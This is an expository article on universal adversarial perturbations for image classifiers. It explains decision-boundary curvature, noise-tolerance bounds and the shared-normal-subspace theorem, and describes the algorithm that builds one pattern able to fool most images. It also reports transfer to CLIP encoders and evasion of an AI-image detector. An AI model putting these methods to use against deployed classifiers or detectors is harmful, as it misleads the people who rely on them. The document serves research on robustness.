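# Decision-boundary curvature and shared subspaces as explanations of universal adversarial perturbations

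## Universal perturbations, decision boundaries and curvature

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image that is too slight for a person to notice but makes a neural network mislabel the image. Usually an attacker has to compute a new one for every image. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single small pattern of pixel changes, computed once, that alters the label a classifier assigns to most images it is added to, including images that were not used to compute it.

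Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found universal perturbations for the leading image classifiers of the time in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, presented at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2017. They proposed a geometric explanation based on what the surfaces separating classes in the space of all images have in common around different images.

### Class scores and decision boundaries

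An image can be represented as a list of d numbers, or equivalently as a point x in d-dimensional space. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so d is about 150,000. The classifier computes one score per class, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, and outputs the class with the highest score.

The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs at which their scores are equal. If the network assigns x to class i, and j is a competing class, the difference between their scores at a point z is F(z) = f_j(z) − f_i(z). F is negative at x, zero on the boundary and positive on the far side. The single equation F(z) = 0 in d unknowns defines a surface of d − 1 dimensions, so the boundary is a curve in a two-dimensional drawing.

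The minimal perturbation r(x) is the shortest vector that takes x to the decision boundary. Its length ‖r(x)‖, the distance from x to the boundary, is small. *The Robustness of Deep Networks*, a review by Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), reports that the average for two ImageNet classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, is about a hundredth of the length of a typical image.

The vector r(x) always meets the boundary at a right angle. A ball growing around x first touches the boundary at the point nearest x. If the boundary crossed the ball's surface at an angle there, part of it would lie inside the ball, closer to x than the nearest point. The two surfaces must therefore be tangent, and the radius r(x) is perpendicular to both. This perpendicular direction is the boundary's normal at that point, so r(x) gives the boundary's orientation near x. For a linear classifier, with F(x) =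 w·x + b, the normal is w everywhere and the distance to the boundary is |F(x)|/‖w‖. In a deep network, both the normal and the distance can change from image to image.

### The ImageNet result

A universal perturbation is a fixed vector v with norm at most ξ such that, for an image x drawn at random from the distribution of natural images, the network's predicted labels for x and x + v differ with probability at least 1 − δ. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes. An image counts as fooled even if the network misclassified it before and classifies it correctly after v is added.

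Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues limited the size of perturbations using two norms. They set a limit of 2,000 on the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary length, and a limit of 10 on the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The average image in their test set has an ℓ2 norm of about 50,000 and an ℓ∞ norm of about 250, so each limit is about 4 percent of the average image's norm.

Each perturbation was built from 10,000 training images. The procedure starts with v = 0 and goes through the images in turn. Whenever adding v to an image does not change the classifier's label, the procedure finds the shortest extra vector that would push the perturbed image across the decision boundary. It adds that vector to v and shrinks the result to the permitted norm if it is too large. It repeats these passes until v changes the labels of enough of the 10,000 images. The procedure does not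 look for the smallest universal perturbation, and it uses no information about the shape of the boundary beyond those shortest steps.

The test covered six convolutional networks trained to classify photographs into ImageNet's thousand categories. The table gives fooling rates, in percent, on 50,000 validation images that were not used to build the perturbations. The last column shows how well the ℓ∞ perturbation built for each network fooled the other five.

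| Network | ℓ∞ norm 10 | ℓ2 norm 2,000 | ℓ∞ perturbation on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7 | 87.0 | 42.1 to 71.8 |
| CaffeNet | 93.3 | 85.6 | 39.9 to 74.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0 | 88.5 | 45.5 to 50.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9 | 82.0 | 39.2 to 46.2 |
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 90.3 | 55.8 to 73.1 |
| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 84.5 | 53.6 to 73.5 |

The perturbations fooled networks on unseen images almost as often as on the images used to build them, and the two rates never differed by more than 2.4 percentage points. A perturbation built from only 500 images, fewer than one per category, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30 percent of the validation set. Perturbations transferred only partially between networks. Transfer rates were highest between closely related networks, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19, and elsewhere a perturbation built for one network often failed to fool another on half the images or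 more.

A network has more than one universal perturbation. Shuffling the order of the images produced five for GoogLeNet whose normalized inner products (the cosines of the angles between them) stayed below 0.1, so every pair was more than 84 degrees apart. The five are nearly orthogonal, but this doesn't show that they are unrelated. Two random vectors in 150,000 dimensions would typically have a normalized inner product nearer 0.003, and the five patterns look alike.

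Retraining also gave evidence of this variety. The group trained VGG-F further on images carrying perturbations from a pool of ten, then computed a new perturbation for the retrained network. It still fooled the network on 76.2 percent of validation images, down from 93.7 percent before retraining. After a second round, the rate was 80.0 percent.

Later results showed that these numbers understated how vulnerable the networks were. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, reached between 93 and 98 percent at the same ℓ∞ norm on four of the six networks and on AlexNet, a close relative of CaffeNet. Universal perturbations also work against newer models. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, attacked CLIP encoders, which learn to match images with captions. One perturbation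 with an ℓ∞ limit of 12, built on a pool of 64 encoders, removed on average about three quarters of the classification accuracy of nine encoders outside the pool. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) reports a single pattern, confined to a band of the picture, that gets about 35 percent of synthetic images past a detector of AI-generated images. Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), in their survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, list counterparts for text classifiers and speech recognition.

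### Why a single vector should not work

At ℓ2 norm 2,000 on CaffeNet, the universal perturbation fools about 85 percent of validation images, while a random vector of the same norm fools about 10 percent. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried the adversarial perturbation of one randomly picked image, the sum of the adversarial perturbations of many images, and the average ImageNet picture, each scaled to a comparable norm. All of them did much worse than the universal perturbation, so having some structure, or even being adversarial for some image, is not enough for a vector to match it.

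The size of the gap is puzzling. Suppose the boundary near each image is flat. Then v changes the label of x only if v's component along the normal to the boundary is at least ‖r(x)‖. In a space of high dimension d, a random vector has only a tiny component along any given direction. The random noise needed to change a label is therefore longer than r(x) by a factor of about √d, as Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) showed in *Robustness of classifiers*.

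If the normals at different images pointed in unrelated directions, a fixed v would do no better on a new image than a random vector. One could still tune v to the 10,000 images used to build it, but the tuning would not help on any others. In the experiments, it carried over almost completely. Some property of the boundary must therefore repeat from one natural image to the next. The argument does not identify that property, and because it assumed flat boundaries, it does not rule out that the property is how the boundaries curve.

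### Curvature, starting from a circle

The curvature of a circle of radius R is 1/R, so a small circle is strongly curved and a very large one is nearly straight. A straight line has curvature zero. For any other smooth curve, the curvature at a point is that of the circle that fits the curve most closely there.

An input x lies at distance r from a boundary curve, and z is the nearest point on the curve. If the boundary is a straight line, a sideways step from x, at right angles to the line from x to z, runs parallel to the boundary and never crosses it. If the boundary is a circle of radius R with x inside it, a long enough sideways step does cross. The centre lies on the line through z and x, at distance R − r from x, so by Pythagoras the step reaches the boundary at length √(2Rr − r²). This is about 4.4 times the distance to the boundary when R = 10r, and about 14 times when R = 100r.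 (R cannot be smaller than r, because some other point of the boundary would then be nearer to x than z is.) If the curve bends the other way, with its centre on the far side, the sideways step only takes the input further from the boundary.

Under this convention, curvature is positive where the boundary bends around the input, so a step in that direction crosses it sooner than it would cross a flat boundary, and negative where the boundary bends away. The sign also depends on which side of the boundary the input x is on, so moving x to the other side makes positive curvature negative. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) use this reversal in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* to distinguish perturbed images from clean ones.

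In d dimensions, a boundary can curve differently in different directions, just as a mountain pass curves up towards the peaks on either side and down along the road. To measure the boundary's curvature at z in a tangent direction v, we intersect the boundary with the plane through z spanned by v and the normal. This intersection, called a normal section, is a plane curve, and its curvature at z is the curvature of the boundary in direction v.

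The formula comes from expanding F around z. Let ∇F be the gradient of F at z, which points along the normal and away from x, and let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of F at z. Take v to have length 1. Move a distance t along v and a distance s along the normal. To leading order,

F ≈ ‖∇F‖ s + ½ t² vᵀHv.

There is no term proportional to t alone, because v runs along the boundary and F does not change to first order in that direction. Setting F to zero gives the shape of the normal section, s = −½ κ t², where

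κ(z, v) = vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖.

For a v of any other length, the formula also divides by ‖v‖². When κ is positive, s is negative, so the boundary curves back towards x, as the convention requires. A circle of radius R around the input has s ≈ −t²/(2R) near the point of contact, which agrees with κ = 1/R. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, give the same formula but write F as f_i − f_j. If i is the input's own class, that order reverses the sign of the right-hand side, so they set the sign separately, from the position of the input. Here F takes the competing class first, so the formula agrees with the convention directly.

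Each boundary point has d − 1 mutually perpendicular principal directions, whose curvatures determine the curvature in every other direction along the boundary. The first is the direction of greatest curvature, the second is the direction of greatest curvature among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. Their curvatures, called the principal curvatures, are the eigenvalues of PHP/‖∇F‖ for eigenvectors tangent to the boundary, where P is the projection that removes any component along the normal.

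The curvature in any other direction along the boundary is an average of the principal curvatures, weighted by how much of each principal direction it contains. A random direction contains a little of each. If the boundary bends sharply in a few dozen directions and hardly at all in the other 150,000, it will look almost flat along a random direction, and random noise would not reveal that the sharply curved directions exist.

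A coarser measure summarizes the curvature of the whole boundary in a single number. At each boundary point, Fawzi and colleagues find the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it, and they keep the smaller of the two. They define curvature as the inverse of the smallest radius kept over all boundary points. This curvature has no sign, and it is zero for a linear classifier because balls of any size fit.

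### Shared normals or shared bending

The decision boundary could have a similar orientation near different images, or it could curve in a similar way. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) worked out both possibilities in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* and got somewhat different results for each.

Moving along a line from an input can cross a flat boundary in only one direction. Take a linear classifier with two equally common classes and a long enough vector v perpendicular to its boundary. Adding v carries one class across the boundary and pushes the other further away, while subtracting v does the reverse. As a universal perturbation, v therefore changes the label of only half the data. A universal direction has a weaker definition: for most inputs, either adding or subtracting v changes the label. In this example, that holds for every input. With positive curvature,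 the boundary bends towards the input by ½κt² at a step t along a curved direction. This amount is the same for t and −t, so steps either way bring the boundary closer.

Both explanations rely on a shared subspace, of dimension m far below d, that has the same geometric property near most images. In the flat explanation, the subspace contains most of the normals, at least approximately, so a vector chosen within it has a sizeable component towards or away from the boundary at almost every image. In the curved explanation, the boundary near most images is positively curved along most directions in the subspace, so a moderate step within the subspace crosses the boundary even where the step is perpendicular to the normal.

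## How much random noise a classifier tolerates

The direction of random noise is drawn uniformly from all directions in input space. For a linear classifier, a short calculation explains the factor of √d, but curved boundaries require a longer analysis.

### A random direction and a flat boundary

Let x lie at distance r from a flat boundary, and let n be the normal of length 1 that points from x towards it. A step of length t along a unit vector v brings x closer to the boundary by t(v·n), so it arrives when

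t = r / (v·n).

A negative t means that we must subtract v rather than add it to reach the boundary. Because v has length 1, the squares of its d coordinates sum to 1. The direction of v is drawn uniformly, so each square has the same average, 1/d. We can choose the axes so that n is one of them, so (v·n)² also averages 1/d. The typical size of v·n is therefore about 1/√d, and the typical step is about √d times r. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388.

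In high dimensions, v·n is very nearly normal, with standard deviation 1/√d. Adding a random vector of length r√d therefore changes the label with a probability of about 16 percent. At half that length the probability is about 2 percent, and at one tenth that length it is about 1 in 10²³.

### The worst vector in a random subspace

With semi-random noise, an attacker picks the shortest label-changing vector in a random subspace S of dimension m. When m = 1, this is random noise with a free choice of sign, and when m = d, it is the minimal perturbation.

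Let P be the projection onto S. For any v in S, v·n equals v·Pn, because the rest of n is perpendicular to S. The unit vector in S that maximizes this product points along Pn and gives ‖Pn‖, so the shortest label-changing vector in S has length r/‖Pn‖. Projecting a fixed unit vector onto a random m-dimensional subspace gives the same distribution of lengths as projecting a random unit vector onto m fixed axes. The squares of a random unit vector's d coordinates sum to 1, so each averages 1/d. Therefore ‖Pn‖² averages m/d, and the attacker needs a vector of length about √(d/m) r.

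Because the required perturbation grows with the square root of d/m, an attacker confined to a random subspace with 1 percent of the dimensions needs only ten times the minimal perturbation. Fawzi and colleagues illustrated this with a subspace that was not strictly random, spanned by shifted and rescaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", with d/m about 228. Adding an imperceptible combination of these words to an image made a network label it "Pineapple".

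Their theorem for linear classifiers puts constants on the law. Write r_S for the shortest label-changing vector in S and δ for a failure probability that one is free to choose. Then

√ζ₁ √(d/m) r ≤ ‖r_S‖ ≤ √ζ₂ √(d/m) r,

where

ζ₁ = 1 / (1 + 2√(ln(1/δ)/m) + 2 ln(1/δ)/m),

ζ₂ = 1 / max(δ^(2/m)/e, 1 − √(2(1 − δ^(2/m)))).

The proof bounds the probability that ‖Pn‖² is far from its average. For β < 1, the probability that it falls below βm/d is at most exp((m/2)(1 − β + ln β)), and the same expression bounds the probability that it exceeds βm/d when β > 1. Choosing a β on each side of 1 that makes this expression at most δ gives 1/ζ₂ and 1/ζ₁. Both bounds hold with probability at least 1 − 2δ for two classes, but this drops to 1 − 2(L + 1)δ for L classes because the lower bound has to hold for every competing class at once.

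### Curved boundaries

On ImageNet, a random step that reaches the boundary is hundreds of times longer than r. The curvature at the nearest boundary point doesn't reliably describe the boundary that far away, so Fawzi and colleagues' theorem instead uses their inscribed-ball curvature κ. The smallest ball radius is R = 1/κ.

Let z be the boundary point nearest to x. A ball of radius R touches the boundary at z from the far side. This ball lies entirely in the competing class's region, so any vector from x that reaches it changes the label, and the distance to the ball is an upper bound on ‖r_S‖. A second ball, on the near side, contains x and lies entirely in x's own region. A vector must leave this ball to change the label, which gives the lower bound.

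Both bounds now come down to a line from x meeting a circle. If the line makes an angle θ with the normal, it meets a flat boundary at distance r/cos θ. Replacing the flat boundary with the circle multiplies this distance by a factor between 1 − 0.625 κr tan²θ and 1 + 2.25 κr tan²θ. The upper estimate requires tan²θ ≤ 0.2/(κr), since a line that is too oblique can miss the ball altogether. The linear theorem already limits 1/cos²θ to ζ₂d/m, and putting this in gives the curvature condition

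κr ≤ (0.2/ζ₂)(m/d).

When it holds, the linear bounds survive with slightly looser constants:

0.875 √ζ₁ √(d/m) r ≤ ‖r_S‖ ≤ 1.45 √ζ₂ √(d/m) r.

For two classes, the probability is at least 1 − 4δ, and for L classes it is at least 1 − 4(L + 2)δ. The condition applies separately to each pair of classes, and only to boundaries close enough to matter. Sharp corners where the boundaries of several classes meet do not violate it.

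The factor m/d arises because the attacker's vector travels about √(d/m) r sideways. Over that distance, a boundary of curvature κ bends by about ½κ(d/m)r², which is small compared with r only if κr is small compared with m/d.

### What the constants amount to

The table evaluates the formulas at δ = 0.05. The last two columns give the largest product κr that the condition allows for CIFAR-10 (small colour images, d = 3,072) and ImageNet (d = 150,528).

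| m | √ζ₁ | √ζ₂ | Largest κr, CIFAR-10 | Largest κr, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 33 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | 0.61 | 2.2 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 250 | 0.90 | 1.13 | 1.3 × 10⁻² | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,505 | 0.96 | 1.05 | 8.9 × 10⁻² | 1.8 × 10⁻³ |

The theorem's bounds are tight when m is a few hundred or more. For random noise, where m = 1, the upper bound is a hundred times the lower. Much of that range reflects real variation, because a random direction can run almost parallel to the boundary. The normal approximation puts the middle 90 percent of cases between 0.51 and 16 times √d r.

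On CIFAR-10, the curvature condition at m = 1 requires a boundary whose tightest ball has a radius about 17 million times the distance r. The sideways-travel argument suggests that curvature starts to matter only when κr is around 2/d, or 6.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is about ten thousand times the condition's limit on κr. Most of the difference comes from ζ₂, which is about 1,087 here because the proof must also cover the nearly parallel directions.

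The guarantee is even weaker for many classes. With ten classes and δ = 0.05, the stated probability for a linear classifier is 1 − 22 × 0.05, which is negative, so the theorem gives no guarantee. A 90 percent guarantee needs δ of about 0.0045, and at m = 1 the lower constant is then 0.25 and the upper constant about 360. The lower constant barely changes, though, and for a linear classifier the lower bound is the one that shows tolerance to noise.

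### Semi-random noise in trained networks

Fawzi and colleagues tested the law on LeNet, an early convolutional network, and on the ImageNet networks VGG-F and VGG-19. For each of 1,000 images per network, they drew a new random subspace, searched for the shortest vector in it that changed the label, and divided that vector's length by the length of the minimal perturbation. The average ratio multiplied by √(m/d) is β, which should be 1 if the law holds. β is 1 by definition when m/d = 1. The table shows the mean and standard deviation for smaller subspaces.

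| m/d | LeNet (MNIST digits) | LeNet (CIFAR-10) | VGG-F (ImageNet) | VGG-19 (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.01 |
| 1/16 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.02 ± 0.03 |
| 1/36 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.02 ± 0.05 |
| 1/64 | 1.01 ± 0.26 | 1.06 ± 0.14 | 1.03 ± 0.05 | 1.03 ± 0.06 |
| 1/100 | 1.05 ± 0.34 | 1.10 ± 0.19 | 1.04 ± 0.06 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

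No mean differs from its predicted value by more than 10 percent. The small excess on ImageNet is too large to come from random subspaces alone, which would add less than 0.1 percent for a flat boundary at m/d = 1/100. Boundaries that curve slightly away from the image would produce this excess, as would a search that sometimes misses the shortest vector.

The smallest subspace in the table has about 1,500 dimensions for ImageNet and about 8 for MNIST. The experiment therefore confirms the √(d/m) scaling where the theorem was already tight, but the m = 1 case must be extrapolated.

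Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, repeated the test with success rates instead of average lengths. They attacked a ResNet50 on 10,000 ImageNet images, confining each attack to a random subset of the input values, and also attacked smaller networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. If the law holds, an attack with ℓ2 budget ε in m dimensions should succeed as often as one with budget ε√(m/d) in all d dimensions. The success-rate curves for different m nearly coincided after this rescaling. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the factor was m/d, as the same linear calculation predicts.

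### How anyone knows the curvature

One conference reviewer of Fawzi and colleagues' 2016 paper asked how we know the curvature of decision boundaries for general classifiers. Another objected that the assumption of small, well-defined curvature fails for discontinuous boundaries.

The published paper plots slices of the decision boundaries instead of estimating κ, which is hard to do in so many dimensions. Each slice passes through a randomly chosen image, in the plane spanned by that image's minimal perturbation and one random direction. The boundaries look almost straight except at junctions between classes. For one of the plotted classifiers, the curvature read off the curves would satisfy the condition for m as small as a thousandth of d. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledged that this curvature is not the κ in their theorem. A slice along a random direction can also miss a few sharply curved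 directions, which later measurements found.

The reviewer understated the smoothness objection. Networks with piecewise linear units have boundaries made of flat pieces joined at creases. No ball of positive radius fits into a crease from the inside, so κ is infinite and the theorem does not strictly apply.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, replaced the curvature condition with one that allows creases in the boundary. The condition uses two planes parallel to the boundary's tangent at the point nearest x, one γr before that point and one γr beyond it. Within a large enough ball around x, every point on the near side of the first plane must have x's label, and every point past the second must have a different label. The boundary can take any shape between the planes, and the condition only has to hold near actual data. The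 linear bounds then carry over with factors of 1 − γ and 1 + γ, even if the condition holds only with high probability.

### Tests with random noise itself

Franceschi and colleagues also looked for the noise level at which a small share ε of draws changes the label, rather than bounding the length needed along almost every direction. This suits m = 1 better because directions nearly parallel to the boundary no longer matter. For Gaussian noise of equal strength in every coordinate, a linear classifier's tolerance lies between √(1/(2 ln(1/ε))) and √(1/(1 − √(3ε))) times √d r. At ε = 1.5 percent, these factors are 0.34 and 1.13, a far narrower range than 0.31 to 33.

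For noise drawn uniformly from an ℓ∞ ball, with distances also measured in ℓ∞, the factor depends on the classifier. It is about 0.8√d for a typical normal to the decision boundary, but close to 1 for a classifier that uses only one pixel. On 200 ImageNet images, an estimate calibrated on a linear digit classifier closely predicted VGG-19's noise tolerance for a range of norms. It also predicted how coarsely an image can be quantized before its label changes, and most images kept their label when reduced to 3 bits. The predictions were less accurate for noise confined to near-white pixels. In images with many such pixels, the network sometimes tolerated more noise than the bounds allow, perhaps because white pixels often belong to the background, so the normals are not random with respect to those pixels.

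Suppose an image lies at distance r from a flat boundary. If Gaussian noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate, its component along the normal to the boundary also has standard deviation σ, so the share of noisy images that cross the boundary is exactly μ = Φ(−r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) solves this for the distance, giving r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). For example, if a linear model errs on 1 percent of noisy CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.1, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the nearest error lies at distance 0.23, while the typical noise vector has length 5.54.

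They then measured, for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the noise level σ that produces a 1 percent error rate and the distance to the nearest error that an attack could find. Most images lay close to the linear prediction. A network trained on adversarial examples deviated most, and its nearest errors were further away than its noise tolerance implied.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved that noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius ρ in d dimensions crosses a flat boundary at distance r with probability at most ½(1 − r²/ρ²)^(d/2). For ImageNet, this bound is about 10⁻³²⁹ when ρ is ten times r. Label changes were much more common in their experiments. They took images on which an attack had succeeded and tested each with 2,000 random perturbations up to ten times as long as the attack. At least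 one perturbation changed the label for 2.5 percent of these images with ResNet50 and 1.4 percent with VGG19. For two-class problems on CIFAR-10, the median share was about 41 percent.

If the attack overestimated r by a factor of about 1.6, that could explain the CIFAR-10 result, given 2,000 tries per image. The few ImageNet exceptions would require a factor above ten, so the boundary may well not be flat for those images. Still, about 98 percent of the attackable ImageNet images withstood every random perturbation.

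A classifier's tolerance to random noise is always relative to r, the distance from the input to the decision boundary. Sutton and colleagues constructed two classes with no gap between them, so typical distances to the boundary shrink as the dimension d grows. Random noise of fixed length therefore keeps changing labels, however large d is.

Random and worst-case perturbations also have different effects in a linear regression model. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that the gap between ordinary error and error under all but a fixed share of random perturbations vanishes as the dimension d grows, while the gap for worst-case perturbations remains.

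### From the norm gap to correlated boundaries

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put √d r at about 2 × 10⁴ for most ImageNet images, which implies an r of about 52, or a thousandth of the average image's norm. Their universal perturbations have an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, a tenth of √d r. The review cited earlier gave an average distance ten times as large as this r, which would widen the gap further.

If decision boundaries are flat, random noise with a norm of a tenth of √d r should almost never change a label. Random vectors of norm 2,000 nevertheless change the labels of 10 percent of images, so those images must have a boundary that is much closer than is typical or far from flat.

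The semi-random law gives another measure of the gap. Setting √(d/m) r equal to 2,000 gives m = 100. A single fixed vector therefore fools the classifier on most images at the same norm an attacker would need if they chose the best vector for each image from a random 100-dimensional subspace.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded from this gap that the boundaries near different images must be correlated. A rough calculation supports this conclusion, even for the 10,000 images used to build the perturbation. If every image lies at distance 52 from a flat boundary, v needs a component of at least 52 along an image's normal to fool it. If the 10,000 normals are also mutually perpendicular, the squares of these components sum to at most ‖v‖², which is 4 million. Each fooled image contributes at least about 2,700 to that sum, so v can fool at most about 1,500 images, or 15 percent. Random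 normals would be only nearly perpendicular, which raises the limit to about 24 percent, still far below the 85 percent fooled by the perturbation built for CaffeNet.

This count rules out flat boundaries with unrelated normals. It leaves open flat boundaries with related normals, and boundaries that bend along v.

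## Flat boundaries whose normals share a subspace

If decision boundaries are flat, one vector can fool the classifier on most images only if the boundaries' normals are concentrated in a small part of image space. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether this is true of CaffeNet.

### The singular values of the normals

They computed the minimal perturbation r(x) for images from ImageNet's validation set, scaled each one to length 1, and made the results the columns of a matrix:

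N = [ r(x₁)/‖r(x₁)‖ … r(xₙ)/‖r(xₙ)‖ ].

The i-th column of N, written nᵢ, is the unit normal at image xᵢ. The first singular vector of N is the unit vector u that maximizes the sum of (u·nᵢ)² over all images, and the maximum is σ₁², the square of the first singular value. Each later singular vector maximizes the same sum among unit vectors perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Because every column has length 1, the squared singular values add up to n, the number of images, so σₖ²/n is the share of the normals' total squared length that lies along the k-th singular vector.

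For a binary linear classifier, every normal points along w or −w, so the first singular value is √n and the rest are zero. If the normals pointed in random directions, they would spread over all the available dimensions and the singular values would decline slowly. CaffeNet's singular values fell quickly, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that a subspace with far fewer than 150,000 dimensions contains most of the normals near natural images.

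To test whether vectors from this subspace fool the classifier, they added a random vector of norm 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors to images that they had not used to compute N. It fooled the classifier on nearly 38 percent of these images, compared with 10 percent for a random vector from the whole space and 85 percent for their universal perturbation. They attributed the gap between 38 and 85 percent to their algorithm choosing a particular direction instead of a random one.

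Some of this gap is unavoidable with flat boundaries. A random draw is as likely to produce −v as v, and at most one of the two crosses a given flat boundary. So random vectors of any length can move, on average, at most half of the images across their nearest boundaries. The 38 percent is closer to this 50 percent limit than to 100 percent.

### The flat-boundary theorem

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues later proved, under two assumptions, that a shared subspace of normals implies a universal direction. They measured lengths in units of the distance to the boundary, so that ‖r(x)‖ = 1 for every image.

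The first is that a subspace S of dimension m nearly contains the normals. If P is the projection onto S, then ‖P r(x)‖ ≥ 1 − ξ for almost every image. (Here ξ is the part of the normal that the subspace may miss. Earlier it stood for the norm limit.)

The second is that boundaries are flat out to a distance ρ, in the sense that for any v of length at most ρ with |r(x)·v| ≥ 1, either x + v or x − v has a different label from x. A boundary that bends towards the image also meets this condition, but one that bends away may not.

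If both assumptions hold with

ρ = √(em) / (δ(1 − ξ)),

where e is 2.718…, then there is a vector v of length at most ρ such that, for a share of at least 1 − δ of images, adding v or subtracting v changes the label.

The proof draws v at random from the vectors of length ρ in S. Let p(v) be the share of images for which v or −v changes the label. For some v, p(v) is at least its average, so it is enough to show that this average is at least 1 − δ.

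This average is the probability that a random v works on a random image. We can average in either order, so we fix the image and average over v first, which involves only one normal at a time.

For a fixed image x, the flatness assumption means that v or −v works whenever |r(x)·v| ≥ 1. Since v lies in S, the part of r(x) outside S contributes nothing, and r(x)·v equals P r(x)·v. Let a be the unit vector along P r(x), and let u be the unit vector along v. Because ‖P r(x)‖ is at least 1 − ξ, it is enough that

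|a·u| ≥ 1 / (ρ(1 − ξ)) = δ/√(em).

The number a·u is one coordinate of a random unit vector in m dimensions, so its square averages 1/m. By the bound on random projections from the previous section, applied to one coordinate out of m, (a·u)² falls below β/m with probability at most exp(½(1 − β + ln β)). Setting β = δ²/e makes this bound δ exp(−δ²/(2e)), which is less than δ. A random v therefore fails on x with probability below δ. This holds for almost every image, so p(v) averages at least 1 − δ, which completes the proof.

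The argument also shows that at least half of the vectors of length ρ in S fail on at most 2δ of the images, because the share of images on which such a vector fails averages at most δ. An attacker who knows S can therefore draw vectors from it at random, as in the CaffeNet test.

### A worked example

Take CIFAR-10 images, with d = 3,072, and suppose that a subspace of dimension m = 100 contains all the normals, so ξ = 0. For δ = 0.1, the theorem gives

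ρ = √(100e)/0.1 ≈ 165,

so some vector at most 165 times as long as the distance to the boundary is a universal direction for 90 percent of images.

For a fair comparison, we should hold random noise to the same 90 percent standard. The whole space contains every normal, so the theorem applies with m = d and gives √(3,072e)/0.1 ≈ 914. Using the shared subspace reduces the required length by a factor of √(d/m), or about 5.5. With ImageNet's 150,528 dimensions and the same m, the factor would be about 39.

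Both lengths are about twice what is needed. In 100 dimensions, a·u is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/10, so |a·u| falls below 0.0126 in a tenth of draws. A length of about 80 is therefore enough. The same calculation for random noise gives about 441, so the ratio is still 5.5.

The bound grows as 1/δ because a random vector is always nearly perpendicular to some of the normals. Halving δ, the share of images that the vector fails to fool, doubles the bound on its length.

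The same reasoning can be checked against the CaffeNet test. If a random vector of norm 2,000 is drawn from a 100-dimensional subspace, its component along any normal in that subspace has a standard deviation of 200. If every image lies at distance 52 from its boundary, as the group's figure for √d r implies, the vector crosses the boundary for about 40 percent of images, close to the 38 percent observed. But if every distance is 500, the average suggested by the 2017 review, the prediction drops below 1 percent. Actual distances vary from image to image, and it is unclear from the published figures which value summarizes them better.

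### Directions, vectors and the number of classes

The theorem identifies a line along which images are vulnerable, but not which way each image has to move along it to cross the boundary, because the subspace contains no information about signs. Reversing the sign of any column of N leaves its singular values, and its singular vectors in image space, unchanged. In a binary linear classifier, for example, the two classes have to move in opposite directions along w.

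A universal direction still yields a weaker kind of universal perturbation. Every image that the direction fools changes its label under v or −v, so one of these two vectors must fool at least (1 − δ)/2 of all images.

A linear classifier with L classes computes a score wₖ·x for each class k (plus a constant, which doesn't affect the boundaries' orientation). The boundary between classes i and j has normal wᵢ − wⱼ, which we can write as (wᵢ − w_L) − (wⱼ − w_L). All the normals are therefore linear combinations of the L − 1 vectors w₁ − w_L, …, w_{L−1} − w_L, so they lie in a subspace of at most L − 1 dimensions. The theorem applies with m = L − 1 and ξ = 0. At δ = 0.1, this gives a length of about 49 for ten classes and 521 for ImageNet's thousand. The corresponding length for random noise on ImageNet is about 6,400.

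With many classes, a single vector can also change the predicted label of far more than half of the images. If a direction raises the score of one class faster than that of any other, a long enough step along it moves every image into that class, changing the label of all images not already in it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a similar effect in the deep network GoogLeNet, where a universal perturbation sent the images of most classes to a few dominant labels.

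### Perturbations built from first derivatives

Several groups have built universal perturbations from first derivatives alone. How well these perturbations work indicates how much of a network's vulnerability to universal perturbations its first-order structure can explain.

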